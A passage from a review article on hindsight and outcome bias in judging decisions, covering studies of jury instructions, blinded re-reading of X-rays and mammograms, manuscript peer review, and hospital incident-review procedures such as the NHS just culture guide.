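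With groups this small, the 95% confidence interval for the change runs from a reduction of about 29 points to an increase of about 25, so the experiment could have missed a substantial benefit. The instructions may also have been poorly designed. Participants did not have to write anything down, but Kamin and Rachlinski point out that the earlier successful studies made participants state reasons or list facts. They suggest a verdict form requiring jurors to write out alternatives. Asking for "all the ways" is close to asking for a long list, which Sanna and colleagues later found could increase hindsight bias.

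A review form should ask for a probability estimate before it mentions any threshold, so that reviewers can't fit the number to a verdict. The students who favoured the operator gave an average estimate of about 16% before the flood and 18% after it, while those who did not gave about 7% in both cases. Students may have decided the case first and then chosen a number above or below the 10% threshold to match. Kamin and Rachlinski consider this possible, although they still attribute the difference in verdicts to hindsight bias.

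Conklin (2023), in *I Knew It All Along*, got a better result by giving people an instruction before the evidence. According to the legal news site JD Supra, they gave significantly lower estimates of the likelihood of injury than people who reviewed the same cases without the instruction. The early timing can't fully explain this result, because the judge in Kamin and Rachlinski's experiment also gave an instruction before the evidence. Lower estimates also aren't necessarily less biased, since an instruction can lower every estimate.

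### Whether people can ignore the outcome if they want to

These instructions are based on the assumption that people want to disregard the outcome and need help doing so. Dietvorst and Simonsohn (2019) argue in *Intentionally Biased* that people often use outcome information on purpose. In a task based on Fischhoff's, participants who knew the answer to a question estimated how many others would get it right. About 70% thought using the answer would make their estimates more accurate. In another experiment, participants first said whether they would use the correct answer if they had it, and were then randomly assigned to see it or not. Only those who had said they would use it showed hindsight bias.

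Because participants were randomly assigned to see the answer or not, this is good evidence that willingness matters in that task. A further experiment, with 571 people, tested whether a judge could change that willingness. In a mock murder trial with otherwise weak evidence, the police had recorded the defendant confessing by telephone. Earlier research had found that jurors tend to ignore such a recording if the judge calls it unreliable, but much less often if the objection is that the police had no warrant. Fewer people voted guilty when the judge explained the consequences of allowing searches without warrants than when the judge simply told them to disregard the recording.

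However, a confession differs from the outcome of a decision under review because it is evidence about what the defendant did. Deliberate use of the outcome also can't explain all outcome bias, because Baron and Hershey found the bias in people who said that outcomes should not count, as did Aiyer and colleagues. Explaining to reviewers why the outcome should not count may help those who think it should, but those who already agree need a different technique.

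A 2022 experiment suggests that people can disregard an outcome when they can no longer see it. Ninety psychology students read short accounts of scientific studies, each with two possible results, and judged how probable the results were. They had read about hindsight bias beforehand and knew to answer as if they did not know the result.

| Order of the two judgements | First estimate for the actual result | Second estimate |
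|---|---|---|
| Result absent, then shown | 49.8% | 62.8% |
| Result shown, then absent | 58.9% | 49.2% |

In the second order, students saw the account again without the sentence that gave the result, and were asked to try not to use that result. Their estimates fell back to the level of people who had never known the result. The researchers think that students assumed they were meant to use a prominently displayed result, and took its removal as a sign that they were not meant to use it.

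Two weeks later, 64 of the students judged the same accounts again without being shown the result. They put the probability of the actual result at 63.2% if they had been shown the result when making their last estimate, and at 54.2% if they had not. Their last estimate seems to have influenced the new one, which is a reason not to let reviewers write down a judgement made in hindsight and then reassess the case later.

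An estimate of 49% could also mean that people retreated to the middle of the scale, since there were only two possible results. And no group answered twice with the result still on the page, so part of the fall may have come from being asked again. Still, the idea is easy to try. A reviewer who already knows the outcome could receive a copy of the file with the outcome removed before answering the foreseeability question.

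### Showing reviewers what the decision-maker looked at

Reviewers might also judge foreseeability better if they knew what the decision-maker had been paying attention to. Wu and colleagues ran experiments with blurred photographs in which the estimators had seen a clear version. Among pictures of people, hindsight bias was greater for those where the estimators looked at different places from the original viewers. The researchers then showed 34 estimators the original viewers' gaze as dots moving over the photographs. Each estimator did half the task without the dots and half with them.

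For photographs with a person, the bias fell from 6.7 to 3.2 percentage points. But it also fell from 7.9 to 6.3 points among 37 people who did both halves without dots, and the difference between the two reductions was not significant (p = 0.20). The dots made estimates significantly more accurate overall, compared with the group that never saw them. They had no significant benefit for photographs without a person. The experiment is therefore better evidence that the dots improve accuracy than that they reduce hindsight bias.

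Reviewers rarely have a record of where someone looked, but they often have notes. Wu and colleagues cite a small 1987 study by Davies in which people trying to recall their earlier judgements showed less hindsight bias if they could see what they had written at the time. A reviewer who reads a doctor's notes from before the outcome may benefit in the same way, although recalling one's own judgement is easier than reconstructing a colleague's.

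### Which wordings have support

The wordings below give the substance of what participants read or heard, adapted to a review.

| Wording | Closest test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| "How likely was harm, given the information available then?" | Kamin and Rachlinski | Large difference in verdicts remained |
| "Did the person have good reasons to expect no harm?" | Kneer and Skoczeń | Large gap between endings remained |
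| "How likely is harm?", asked before the outcome is revealed | Kneer and Skoczeń | Less effect on later judgements of reasons, no clear effect on blame |
| "Either of these outcomes was possible. This one occurred." | Kneer and Skoczeń | Reduced the effect on probability, negligence and blame |
| "An independent estimate put the risk at 5%." | Kneer and Skoczeń | Reduced the effect on probability, negligence and blame |
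| "Think of all the ways this could have gone differently." | Kamin and Rachlinski | No detectable benefit in a small experiment |

There is little evidence that a foreseeability question on its own reduces the effect of outcome knowledge. Reviewers have to answer it from memory, which already includes the outcome. The two wordings with the best support both add information, either a second possible outcome or a figure for the risk. A form could provide that information before the foreseeability question.

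These experiments did not test some natural wordings. One is "Would you give the same rating if the patient had recovered?", which asks reviewers to imagine the same case with a different outcome themselves. Another is "What should a competent colleague have noticed?", which may do harm because a reviewer who knows about the clot will think of the sore calf. The experiments also did not test an explanation of why the outcome should not count when reviewing someone's decision.

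The participants were also students and online workers judging strangers in invented cases. A cardiologist reviewing a cardiac death has a view of the risk before reading any expert's figure, and may trust that figure less than Kneer and Skoczeń's participants did, over half of whom rated the risk higher than the expert had.

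## Studies of review with the outcome withheld

Most of the techniques described so far ask a reviewer who knows the outcome to correct for it. If the outcome is withheld, the reviewer has nothing to correct for. This is useful in reviewing X-rays, for example. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* quotes the radiologist Leonard Berlin, who wrote that once someone points out an abnormality on an X-ray, even jurors can see it, and it is then hard to persuade them to excuse a trained radiologist for missing it. Robinson and Mehta (2021), in *Bias in Radiology Litigation*, compare this to the *Where's Waldo?* picture books, in which a reader who has found Waldo once will find him faster even months later. Instructions cannot undo the effect of having seen the abnormality, but a hospital can show the X-ray to a radiologist who has never seen it.

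### Full blinding, staged disclosure and sequential unmasking

In full blinding, the reviewer gives a verdict without ever learning the outcome. McNutt, Abrams and Hasler (2005), in *Diagnosing Diagnostic Mistakes*, argue for this in a commentary on cases that an American patient safety website had presented as errors. In one case, a radiologist who was short of breath read his own chest X-ray as consistent with pneumonia. He died of a heart attack with fluid in his lungs, and several radiologists who knew this read the same X-ray as consistent with fluid. Radiologists often disagree about such X-rays, so McNutt and colleagues don't accept that this was a preventable mistake. They want an independent panel to assess the care without knowing the outcome.

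Their second case suggests what such a panel might notice. A 62-year-old woman with crushing chest pain received treatment for a possible heart attack and died of a tear in the wall of her aorta. McNutt and colleagues assume that for every patient with a tear, 250 have a blocked or narrowed heart artery, and that delaying those patients' treatment to search for a tear would cause an extra 1% of them to die or have a heart attack. By this rough estimate, saving one patient with a tear would harm two or three others. A reviewer who knows that this woman died of a tear is likely to overlook the other 250 patients.

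Staged disclosure loses less information than full blinding, because the reviewer can give a second judgement using whatever the outcome reveals about a sparse record. The organisation should keep both judgements, since Kneer and Skoczeń found that making the first does little to reduce the outcome's effect on the second. *Contextual diagnostic framework for evaluating histopathology grey zones*, a proposal for legal disputes over tissue samples, similarly recommends that the expert first consider the case in its original context.

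In 2008, Krane and colleagues proposed a stricter version for forensic DNA evidence, called sequential unmasking. DNA from a crime scene is often degraded or comes from several people, and an analyst who already knows the suspect's profile may read it into an ambiguous trace. The analyst therefore interprets the trace first, recording which signals look genuine and how many people probably contributed, and only then sees the suspect's profile. The analyst also records any later change to the first interpretation.

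An incident review could copy this by releasing the file in the order the decision-maker received it. In the clot case, the reviewer would read the first examination and write down a diagnosis and a plan, then do the same after the X-ray and again after the blood results, before learning the outcome. This suits decisions that developed over hours or days, where a single cut-off would either reveal too much or leave out later decisions.

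The order in which a reviewer sees the notes and the outcome matters even if the reviewer will eventually use both. *Exploring Preferences for 'Blinding' One's Own Judgment* (Fath, 2020) gives the example of a teacher grading an exam with a multiple-choice section and an essay. The multiple-choice score is evidence of the essay's quality. But a teacher who already knows the score may interpret unclear sentences to match it, and the score then counts twice. Grading the essay first and combining the marks afterwards avoids this. Harm can count twice in the same way if it influences how a reviewer reads the notes and is then used as separate evidence of carelessness.

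### A disputed scan among ordinary ones

Radiology provides the most direct evidence on withholding the outcome, because a second radiologist can look at exactly the image the first one saw. For *Objective Determination of Standard of Care*, Semelka, Ryan and colleagues (2010) sent six CT scans to 31 radiologists. One scan came from a settled malpractice case in which four expert witnesses for the plaintiff had identified three spinal injuries that the original radiologist had not reported. According to AuntMinnie's *AJR study finds holes in malpractice expert witness testimony*, the radiologists were told that the study was about the performance of individual radiologists at their university.

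None of the 31 reported the finding on which the lawsuit was based, a 1 mm widening of the joints of one vertebra. None reported a fracture of another vertebra, but 19 (61.3%) reported the remaining fracture. Spokane Journal's *Study questions use of paid experts in malpractice cases* notes that all 31 correctly identified the findings on a control scan and 30 did so on another scan taken after major trauma, so carelessness alone does not explain what they missed.

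None of the 31 readers reported the widening, so the 95% confidence interval for the share of similar radiologists who would report it runs from 0% to about 11%. The original radiologist therefore did what nearly all similar radiologists would have done. The fracture that 19 radiologists reported is harder to judge, because the other 12 did not report it. Blind re-reading can estimate how many peers would have missed a finding, but someone still has to decide how common a miss must be to count as acceptable.

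The study covers only one disputed case, and it can't show that knowing the outcome caused the disagreement. The expert witnesses knew about the injury, but the plaintiff's lawyers had also selected and paid them. Berlin told AuntMinnie that it did not seem logical for four experts to see abnormalities that none of the 31 saw. He also called using blinded panels in malpractice suits "impractical and naive", because juries hear one expert from each side. That objection applies less to a hospital, which can choose its own reviewers.

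### Mammograms taken before a cancer appeared

An interval breast cancer is one that appears after a normal screening mammogram and before the next one is due. Screening programmes often re-examine the earlier mammogram to find out whether the radiologist should have seen the cancer. Houssami and Hunter (2017), in *The epidemiology, radiology and biological characteristics of interval breast cancers*, report that reviewers classify about 20–25% of these cancers as missed. They warn that review methods differ, including in how much reviewers know about the cases.

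Gordon, Borugian and Warren-Burhenne (2006), in *A True Screening Environment for Review of Interval Breast Cancers*, tested how much knowing the outcome matters. They put the earlier mammograms from 21 interval cancers into the daily work of three experienced radiologists at a busy screening centre. They changed the identifying details so that the films looked current, and added no more than one to a day's work. This review classified 3 of the 21 cancers (14%) as missed, compared with 6 (29%) in the centre's usual review.

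The usual review already hid which films came from women with cancer by mixing 17–20 of those films with 80 normal ones. But the radiologists knew they were taking part in a special review, so they could expect roughly one film in five to show a cancer, while ordinary screening in most programmes finds cancer in fewer than one woman in a hundred. A reviewer who expects the higher rate will look harder at a faint shadow than the original radiologist had reason to.

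However, the difference of three cancers could easily be due to chance. The informed radiologists called six of the cancers positive more often than the uninformed ones did, the uninformed did better on one, and the groups did not differ on the other 14. If knowing about the review had no effect, a split at least as uneven as six to one would occur about one time in eight.

A larger set of readings shows the same pattern. In *Interval breast cancers in screening*, Ciatto, Catarzi and colleagues (2007) had six radiologists review 20 films from interval cancers and 80 from women without cancer in three rounds, with more information each time. "Minimal signs" means the film showed something too slight or unspecific to justify further tests.

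| Films and information given | Classed as screening error | Classed as minimal signs |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers, no information | 24% | 6% |
| Interval cancers, partial information | 33% | 10% |
| Interval cancers, full information | 42% | 20% |
| Women without cancer | 19% | 18% |

With full information, the radiologists found errors in nearly twice as many of the interval cancers. If they judged the healthy women's films in the blinded round, as seems likely, they reported errors only 5 percentage points more often when a cancer had followed than when none had. Most of the "errors" in the first round may therefore reflect how often these radiologists usually query films. A review of harmful cases alone cannot detect this, because it has no harmless cases for comparison.

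The rise from 24% to 42% may not be entirely due to information. The same radiologists saw the same films three times, always in the same order, and people may notice more on a third look even without new information. A comparison group that looked three times without being told anything would have shown how much of the rise came from repeated viewing.

Blinding also did not make the radiologists agree with each other. In the blinded round, their kappa was 0.20, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. For minimal signs it was 0.06. Individual radiologists classed between 10% and 40% of the interval cancers as errors in that round. The verdict on a doctor could therefore depend heavily on who did the review, so it is better to use several blinded reviewers than one.

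*A blind review and an informed review of interval breast cancer cases* describes a larger comparison from the Dutch province of Limburg. Radiologists from two other screening units re-read the earlier films of 92 interval cancers as part of their daily work. Both readings detected 15% of the cancers, and only one of the two detected another 21%. A separate informed review classed 25% as screening errors. The blind review therefore looks more lenient than the informed one if two radiologists have to spot a cancer before it counts as missed, and stricter if one is enough.

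In the Limburg study, about a quarter of the cancers that the informed reviewers called errors had not prompted a recall in either blind reading. Hindsight is the most likely explanation for these verdicts, so an organisation should distrust them. But the blind review also had a drawback, because recall and false positive rates in daily screening increased significantly during the study and afterwards. If the study made radiologists more cautious, healthy women underwent extra tests as a result.

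Ciatto and colleagues concluded that their data supported blinded review. Later programmes haven't always adopted it. *True and missed interval cancer in organized mammographic screening* covers cancers diagnosed in Norway between 2004 and 2016. The reviewers in that study knew about the cancers and classified them by consensus.

### Manuscripts with different results or none

Journal peer review offers a similar test, because reviewers can see a study's result when they judge its methods. *Testing for the Presence of Positive-Outcome Bias in Peer Review* (Emerson et al., 2010) reports a randomised trial at two orthopaedic journals. More than 200 reviewers received one of two versions of an invented manuscript. The methods were identical, but one version reported that a treatment worked and the other reported no difference. Reviewers recommended publication for 97.3% of the positive versions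 and 80.0% of the no-difference versions. They also scored the methods higher in the positive version, at 8.24 out of 10 compared with 7.53.

The researchers had planted the same errors in both versions. Reviewers found an average of 0.85 errors in the version reporting no difference and 0.41 in the version reporting a positive result. These errors were real, unlike the cognitive biases that Zwaan's physicians reported, on which they barely agreed. Reviewers seem to have read more critically when the result was disappointing, so an incident reviewer who doesn't know about the harm could miss some genuine faults. A fixed checklist of things to examine in every file might prevent this, though Emerson and colleagues did not test one.

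The trial compared two results but did not include a group of reviewers who saw no result. Some journals review manuscripts without results, in a format called the registered report. Reviewers assess the question and the methods before the researchers collect the data, and the journal commits to publishing the study whatever the result. Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021) compared 71 registered reports in psychology with 152 ordinary articles. The results supported the first hypothesis in 44% of the registered reports and 96% of the ordinary articles. This difference is consistent with reviewers no longer favouring positive results, but researchers chose the format and may have used registered reports for riskier hypotheses.

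The journal *Comparative Political Studies* tried results-free review for a special issue and accepted three of 19 submissions (Findley and colleagues, 2016). The editors thought that reviewers paid much more attention to theory and research design but struggled with the possibility that a study would find nothing. The trial had no comparison group, so this is only the editors' impression.

The manuscript trial is good evidence that results affect how professionals judge methods in a real reviewing task. It is less useful as a guide to hiding the result in a hospital, because a journal can remove the results section and rewrite the abstract, while months of letters, charts and statements may contain traces of a patient's death.

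### Hiding who hired the expert

Some legal experiments described as "blinded" withhold information other than the outcome. In Robinson and Mehta's summary of an experiment by the lawyers Christopher Robertson and David Yokum, mock jurors heard a malpractice case in which an intermediary had hired one of the experts, who did not know which side the testimony was for. The blinded expert testified for the defence in some versions and for the plaintiff in others. Jurors found blinded experts significantly more credible.

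This experiment does not provide evidence about outcome bias, because an expert who doesn't know who is paying can still know that the patient died. It also measured whom the jurors believed, not whether blinded experts were more accurate. There is other evidence that who hires an expert affects the expert's findings. AuntMinnie's *The back story on asbestos x-ray B readers* describes a study in which six independent specialists re-read chest X-rays that experts retained by plaintiffs' lawyers had judged to show lung changes. In 2,952 readings of 492 X-rays, the independent specialists found abnormalities far less often. Part of that gap could be due to which X-rays the lawyers chose to use.

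In a hospital, the closest equivalent is a reviewer who knows whether the department under review or the patient's family made the request. A coordinator can hide both the requester and the outcome, but should record these as separate measures. If a hospital introduced both at once and its verdicts became milder, it wouldn't know which one had caused the change.

### When reviewers can guess the outcome

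If a committee reviews only cases that ended in serious harm, and its reviewers know this, deleting the outcome from the files hides only the type of harm. Robinson and Mehta make the same point about lawyers, who do not send experts the records of unremarkable patients.

Now suppose the committee adds 60 harmless cases involving similar patients and decisions. Only 20 of the 80 files then involve harm, so a reviewer who finds no other clues should put the probability of harm at 25%. The committee would need many more harmless cases to lower that figure further.

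| Harmless files added to 20 harmful ones | Files to review | Probability of harm for a random file |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 100% |
| 20 | 40 | 50% |
| 60 | 80 | 25% |
| 180 | 200 | 10% |
| 380 | 400 | 5% |

If each review takes three hours, going from 20 files a year to 80 raises the annual reviewing time from 60 hours to 240, or to 480 with two independent reviewers for each file. Including harmless cases also shows how often reviewers criticise care when nothing went wrong, and it may reveal poor care that happened to end well.

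Even 25% is a best case, because files contain clues to the outcome. Suppose that 12 of the 20 harmful files mention an urgent transfer to another ward, but only 6 of the 60 harmless files do. A reviewer who reads about a transfer should then put the probability of harm at 12 in 18, or 67%. Choosing harmless cases that also include urgent transfers would solve this, if the committee has enough of them. Alternatively, if the transfer happened after the decision under review, the coordinator should remove any mention of it from the file.

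Gordon's results suggest that mixing cases may not be enough if reviewers know the purpose of the mixture. About one in five of her informed radiologists' cases were cancers, below one in four, yet they still classified twice as many as missed. Robinson and Mehta describe a similar "sub-rosa" method, in which the disputed scan appears in an expert's normal workload. They consider it difficult in practice because hospital systems generally do not allow staff to store false patient details, and someone has to be available by telephone in case the expert wants to discuss the patient.

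Robinson and Mehta prefer to put the disputed scan in a small set of similar ones and tell the expert that at least one is the subject of a lawsuit. The expert either interprets every scan, or reads each scan with its original report and says whether the report met the standard of care. The second version is closer to peer review, which judges someone else's work. Robinson and Mehta say that lawyers have used these methods in more than 130 lawsuits and that users found them reliable. But Robinson and Mehta run the company that sells the service, and they do not report a comparison with informed experts.

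A hospital that already reviews ordinary cases could add cases involving harm with much less work. *Image Interpretation Discrepancy Rates Measured by External Peer Review* (Merritt and Baram-Clothier, 2013) describes a programme in which experienced academic radiologists reviewed 200 to 300 randomly selected cases for each of 42 radiologists. If a committee added its 20 cases involving harm to 300 such cases, they would make up only about 6% of the total. Random selection alone would supply too few cases involving harm, because serious outcomes are rare. Programmes that screen women every two years mostly report between 8.4 and 21.1 interval cancers per 10,000 screens, so 300 random screens would contain fewer than one on average.

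### What redaction removes and what it leaves behind

Someone has to prepare the blinded file, and that person normally knows the outcome. The obvious approach is to delete everything that refers to it, but this can remove information the decision-maker had. In the clot case, a coordinator who deletes every mention of a clot could remove:

- the doctor's note that a clot was possible but less likely than pneumonia, which is evidence of careful reasoning
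- a clot the patient had five years earlier, which made a new one more likely and would count against the doctor
- a nurse's warning about the sore calf, if it appears in the same entry as the later collapse
- the doctor's only explanation of the decision, because the doctor wrote it in a statement after the death

The coordinator can avoid the first three mistakes by removing information according to when it became available instead of what it is about. The fourth is harder to avoid because a statement written after a death may contain both honest reasons and hindsight. The coordinator could ask the doctor for a version that describes only what they knew and thought at the time, but the doctor would still know the outcome when writing it.

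Redaction can also fail to hide what it should. *Impact of neuroradiologist second opinion on staging and management* compared original reports on head and neck cancer scans with second opinions. The researchers decided they could not disguise which was which. Removing names and places would not have been enough, because the second opinions discussed the original findings and sometimes used clinical information that only became available later. Deleting those passages would have substantially changed the reports.

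Robinson and Mehta think that the nature of medical records makes blinding impractical in most fields, but that radiology is unusually suitable because the parties usually dispute the image itself. The same is probably true of heart tracings and tissue samples. Blinding is less suitable for reviewing a decision that depended on how a patient looked or what a colleague said in the corridor, because the reviewer can judge only the written account.

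### Whether reviewers would choose not to know

If a hospital let reviewers choose whether to see the outcome, experiments suggest that many would look. In *Understanding Outcome Bias*, Brownback and Kuhn (2019) paired students as a principal and an agent for a game with a six-sided die. The principal started with one winning number, and the agent could buy the principal up to four more at 50 cents each. The principal won $6 if the die landed on any of the winning numbers. The principal saw exactly how many numbers the agent had bought and could then pay to reduce the agent's earnings by up to $4.

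The principal could judge the agent's effort entirely from the number of purchases, so the roll of the die added no evidence. Principals who saw the result before deciding on a punishment still punished agents by $0.67 less after a win than after a loss. Another group decided before learning the result, so luck could not affect their decisions. Each extra number bought reduced the punishment by $0.57 in this group and by $0.36 among those who saw the result first. The difference suggests that withholding the outcome makes evaluators more responsive to quality, but it is not statistically significant at the usual threshold (p = 0.08).

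Brownback and Kuhn then let principals choose whether to see the result before deciding the punishment. Nearly 90% looked when it was free, and 30% looked even when it cost them 25 cents. Having the choice did not make them fairer either, as each extra number bought in this group reduced the punishment by only $0.07.

Agents understood the bias better than principals did. When agents controlled what the principal saw, they revealed 85% of wins and 46% of losses. A department that chooses which outcomes to mention in its files for review could also reveal good outcomes more often than bad ones, so someone outside the department should control disclosure.

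Brownback and Kuhn found that independent judges were still biased by the outcome. They asked 99 people with no stake in the game to decide on punishments, at a cost to themselves. Relative to the effect of the agent's effort, luck influenced these people as much as it influenced the principals. In a similar group that could choose whether to see the result, 72% looked when it was free. An external reviewer is therefore no substitute for a blinded one, although the study used online workers and a die rather than professionals and patients.

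Fath studied whether people choose to be blinded to potentially biasing information, in eight experiments with 5,350 people and replications with another 3,720. People often chose to see the information even though they acknowledged that they should not and that it would probably bias them. Getting them to reflect first made them more likely to choose blinding. This suggests that explaining the reason for blinding to reviewers may help, but that their agreement with the principle is not enough.

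How the choice is presented also matters. In *Encouraging self-blinding in hiring*, Fath, Larrick and Soll (2023) gave 798 people with hiring experience a checklist of facts they could receive about job applicants, including potentially biasing ones such as race, gender, name or a photograph.

| How people chose | Average share choosing potentially biasing items |
|---|---|
| Ticked what they wanted to see | 22.3% |
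| Ticked what they did not want to see | 32.1% |
| Chose for somebody else | 21.4% |
| Chose for themselves | 32.9% |

About nine in ten still asked for useful facts such as work experience, whichever way they chose. People asked for race or gender less often (17%) than for a name or photograph (37.3%), which can reveal these less obviously. A review system could apply these findings by withholding the outcome unless the reviewer requests it and someone else approves the request. But reviewers who think outcomes should count, as most of Aiyer's participants did, may ask for the outcome more often than recruiters ask about race.

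### Trials with real incident reviews

None of these studies randomly assigned real incident reviews to blinded and informed reviewers, and no well-known trial has done so. The closest are the vignette experiments by Gupta, Plaum and Strohmaier, in which some professionals read a case without its outcome. But the researchers wrote the cases that way, so nobody had to redact a real file, and the professionals had no reason to think the case had ended in harm.

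A trial would usually need several hospitals to supply enough cases. If informed reviewers approved of the care in 40% of harmful cases and blinded reviewers approved of it in 60%, a trial with one reviewer per case would need about 95 harmful cases in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A hospital with 20 such cases a year would take more than nine years to collect both groups. Each blinded reviewer should also guess the outcome after giving a verdict, to show how much the redacted files still revealed about it.

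## Incident and peer review procedures in use

Hospitals and employers use forms, flowcharts and national rules to review decisions, and many of these include questions meant to keep the review fair. Researchers have often measured whether reviewers using these procedures agree with each other, but much less often whether the procedures reduce the effect of knowing the outcome.

### Foresight and substitution tests

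The psychologist James Reason set out a decision tree for judging culpability in *Managing the Risks of Organizational Accidents* (1997). A manager first considers whether the person intended the action and its consequences, then whether drugs or illness played a part, and then whether the person knowingly broke a procedure. Breaking a procedure points to recklessness only if the procedures were "available, workable, intelligible and correct". If the person did not knowingly break a procedure, the manager applies the substitution test by imagining a colleague with similar training and experience in the same position. If the colleague would probably have done the same, the error is blameless, although a "history of unsafe acts" may call for retraining.

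In 2018 NHS Improvement, then a national body overseeing English hospitals, published *A just culture guide*, which builds on Reason's work. Managers use the guide when an investigation has raised concerns about an individual. It includes a "foresight test" and a "substitution test", each with three questions. Singling out the individual is unlikely to be appropriate if the answer to any foresight question is no or to any substitution question is yes.

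| Question | Where it appears | How knowing about the harm could change the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Were the protocols "workable and in routine use"? | NHS foresight test | A protocol that would have prevented the harm may look more workable than staff found it |
| Did the person "knowingly depart" from them? | NHS foresight test | The reviewer may assume that the person saw a risk that now looks obvious |
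| Would peers "behave in the same way"? | NHS substitution test, with a similar question in Reason's tree | The reviewer may imagine peers who notice the clue that the outcome has made prominent |
| Did the person miss training that peers received? | NHS substitution test | Hardly at all, because training records can settle it |
| Does the person have a history of unsafe acts? | Reason's tree | The reviewer may search harder for earlier lapses after a death |

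Despite its name, the foresight test doesn't require anyone to estimate how likely harm was, so some of its questions are easier to answer from evidence. Suppose a protocol requires doctors to calculate a clot risk score for every breathless patient, and the doctor in the clot case skipped it. A reviewer who knows that the patient died may think the score was easy to do. But if an audit finds that colleagues calculate it for only 30% of such patients, the protocol was not in routine use, regardless of this patient's outcome.

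The substitution test relies more on imagination. Fischhoff's students had much the same task when they guessed how people who did not know the outcome would answer, and most of their bias remained. Asking a manager to imagine what a colleague would have done will probably not work much better.

Organisations can sometimes use real colleagues instead. Semelka's 31 radiologists in effect performed a substitution test when they read a disputed scan without knowing about the lawsuit. *Coping with Hindsight Bias in the Field* (Gordon, 2014) describes a similar exercise for trainee Israeli intelligence officers. The trainees estimate the likelihood of an attack from reports much like those available before the surprise attack that began the Yom Kippur War in 1973, altered just enough to disguise their origin. Year after year they fail to predict the attack, even though the 1973 failure is famous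 in Israel. This is an anecdote from former members of the intelligence corps, not a published result, but a hospital could give its own doctors a disguised case in the same way.

No published experiment seems to have tested whether the NHS guide or Reason's tree reduces outcome bias. Researchers could test the guide by giving managers accounts of the same action, with either a harmless or a fatal outcome, and having half the managers use it.

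### Reviews of deaths and the English incident framework

Many English hospitals examine deaths by structured judgement review, which the Royal College of Physicians promoted through a national programme that began in 2016. The reviewer reads the patient's record and writes explicit judgements about each phase of care, such as the first 24 hours. The reviewer then scores each phase, and the care overall, from 1 (very poor) to 5 (excellent). A low overall score leads to a second review. In some versions of the form, the reviewer also judges whether the death was avoidable.

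Reviewers who score by phase normally have the whole record and know from the start that the patient died. Scoring by phase would be a form of staged disclosure if they received the record one phase at a time. The written judgements let a second reader check the reasoning, but writing out their reasons did not correct the scores of van Sassen's supervisors.

*Hindsight bias critically impacts on clinicians’ assessment of care quality* (2019) reports an online survey that tested whether the outcome affects this kind of case note review. In some cases, doctors were much more critical of identical care when the patient died than when the patient survived. The researchers also warned that a reviewer who knows the patient survived may miss errors the hospital could have learned from.

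Lea (2025), in *Producing effective and achievable safety strategies from adverse event investigations in healthcare*, found that investigators' recommendations tended to blame individuals and focus on changing their behaviour. Under NHS England's Patient Safety Incident Response Framework, introduced in 2022, investigators study how equipment, staffing and working conditions contributed to an incident. They do not rule on blame, liability, preventability or the cause of death.

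Because reviews under the framework do not judge individuals, they avoid the judgement that outcome bias affects most directly. Hindsight can still influence which contributing factors the investigators identify. For example, the finding that "the ward obviously needed another nurse" criticises a manager who also did not know the outcome when deciding the staffing. The claim that the framework reduces hindsight bias is still an assumption.

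### Questions about preventability

Other reviews ask whether staff could have prevented the harm. The answer depends heavily on what "preventable" means, and *What is preventable harm in healthcare?* found little consistency among 127 definitions. More than half were local, and most lacked external validation. The most common kind of definition was harm with an identifiable and modifiable cause. After a death, a reviewer can nearly always find something that, if changed, would have prevented it, so this definition does little to limit hindsight bias. Another kind was harm that followed a failure to comply with an existing guideline. A reviewer can check compliance without knowing the outcome.

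Broad definitions are common in maternity care too. *Preventability of Severe Maternal Morbidity* covers 19 approaches to assessing serious illness in pregnancy and childbirth. Nine of them counted "any action or inaction" by a provider, the system or the patient that may have contributed to a worse illness. On that definition, the death in the clot case was preventable if a scan would have found the clot, even if no competent doctor would have ordered one. The definition may be useful for improving care, but it is not a fair way to judge the doctor.

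Some forms ask reviewers other questions before asking for a judgement. *Design of a prospective cohort study to assess ethnic inequalities* describes a protocol in which a specialist answers 13 questions before rating on a six-point scale whether healthcare caused the injury, and another 13 before rating whether it was preventable. The questions slow the reviewer down, but the reviewer already knows about the injury when answering them.

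Questions about cause have to refer to the outcome. Imperial College London's *Modular Adverse Events Review Form* suggests considering whether the injury would have occurred without the procedure. A wound infection after surgery would not have occurred without the surgery, so healthcare caused it. That doesn't mean the decision to operate was wrong, so a form should separate the judgement about cause from the judgement about the decision.

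Before they learn the outcome, reviewers could answer the questions that McNutt and colleagues recommend. Did the doctor consider a reasonable range of diagnoses? Were the tests appropriate for that range? Did the plan weigh the benefit of finding one disease against the risk of looking for it? McNutt and colleagues offer these questions as a better basis for classifying errors but don't report testing whether the questions reduce bias.

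*Reduce outcome bias through focused reviewer questions*, the Credentialing Resource Center's advice for American hospitals, recommends that the person who screens cases write questions about the process of care for each one. But the screener may know the outcome and reveal it in the questions. A reviewer who reads "Did the doctor consider a blood clot?" can guess how the case ended. Focusing on process is also not enough, because the supervisors in van Sassen's study did so and the outcome still changed their scores.

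### Agreement and explicit criteria

Explicit criteria are standards that reviewers receive before they assess a case and use in place of their own idea of good care. The usual argument for them is that experts disagree without them. In *Variation in Expert Opinion in Medical Malpractice Review* (1996), Posner, Caplan and Cheney had pairs of anaesthesiologists independently judge the care in 103 malpractice claims. The pairs agreed on 62% of the claims.

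Kappa, which Ciatto and colleagues used for mammogram reviews, allows for the agreement expected by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Posner and colleagues reported a kappa of 0.37, which implies that chance alone would have produced about 40% agreement. The anaesthesiologists' agreement was therefore about 22 percentage points above chance, out of a possible 60. Both members of a pair reviewed the same claim, so their disagreements did not arise from one knowing more about the outcome than the other.

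The experiment did not include a group that used explicit criteria, so it does not show that criteria would solve the problem it identified. Structured record reviews can leave much the same disagreement among reviewers. In *Adverse event detection by medical record review is reproducible* (Klein, Rennenberg and colleagues, 2018), reviewers re-examined 50 records of patients who had died. Agreement (kappa) was 0.64 on whether healthcare had harmed the patient, but only 0.32 on whether the harm was potentially preventable.

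Reviewers could agree more and still be just as biased. If a death led both reviewers to condemn every decision, they would agree perfectly. *Methods for evaluating adverse drug event preventability in emergency department patients* compared three ways of judging preventability, using an algorithm, a search for errors and a check against best practice. All three classified about two-thirds of the events as preventable, with excellent overall agreement. Yet the researchers suspected hindsight bias in the algorithm, because it would class a usually harmless drug interaction as "probably preventable" only when harm had occurred. To measure this, they would have needed to include patients who had the same interaction but came to no harm.

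### Tests of workplace investigation tools

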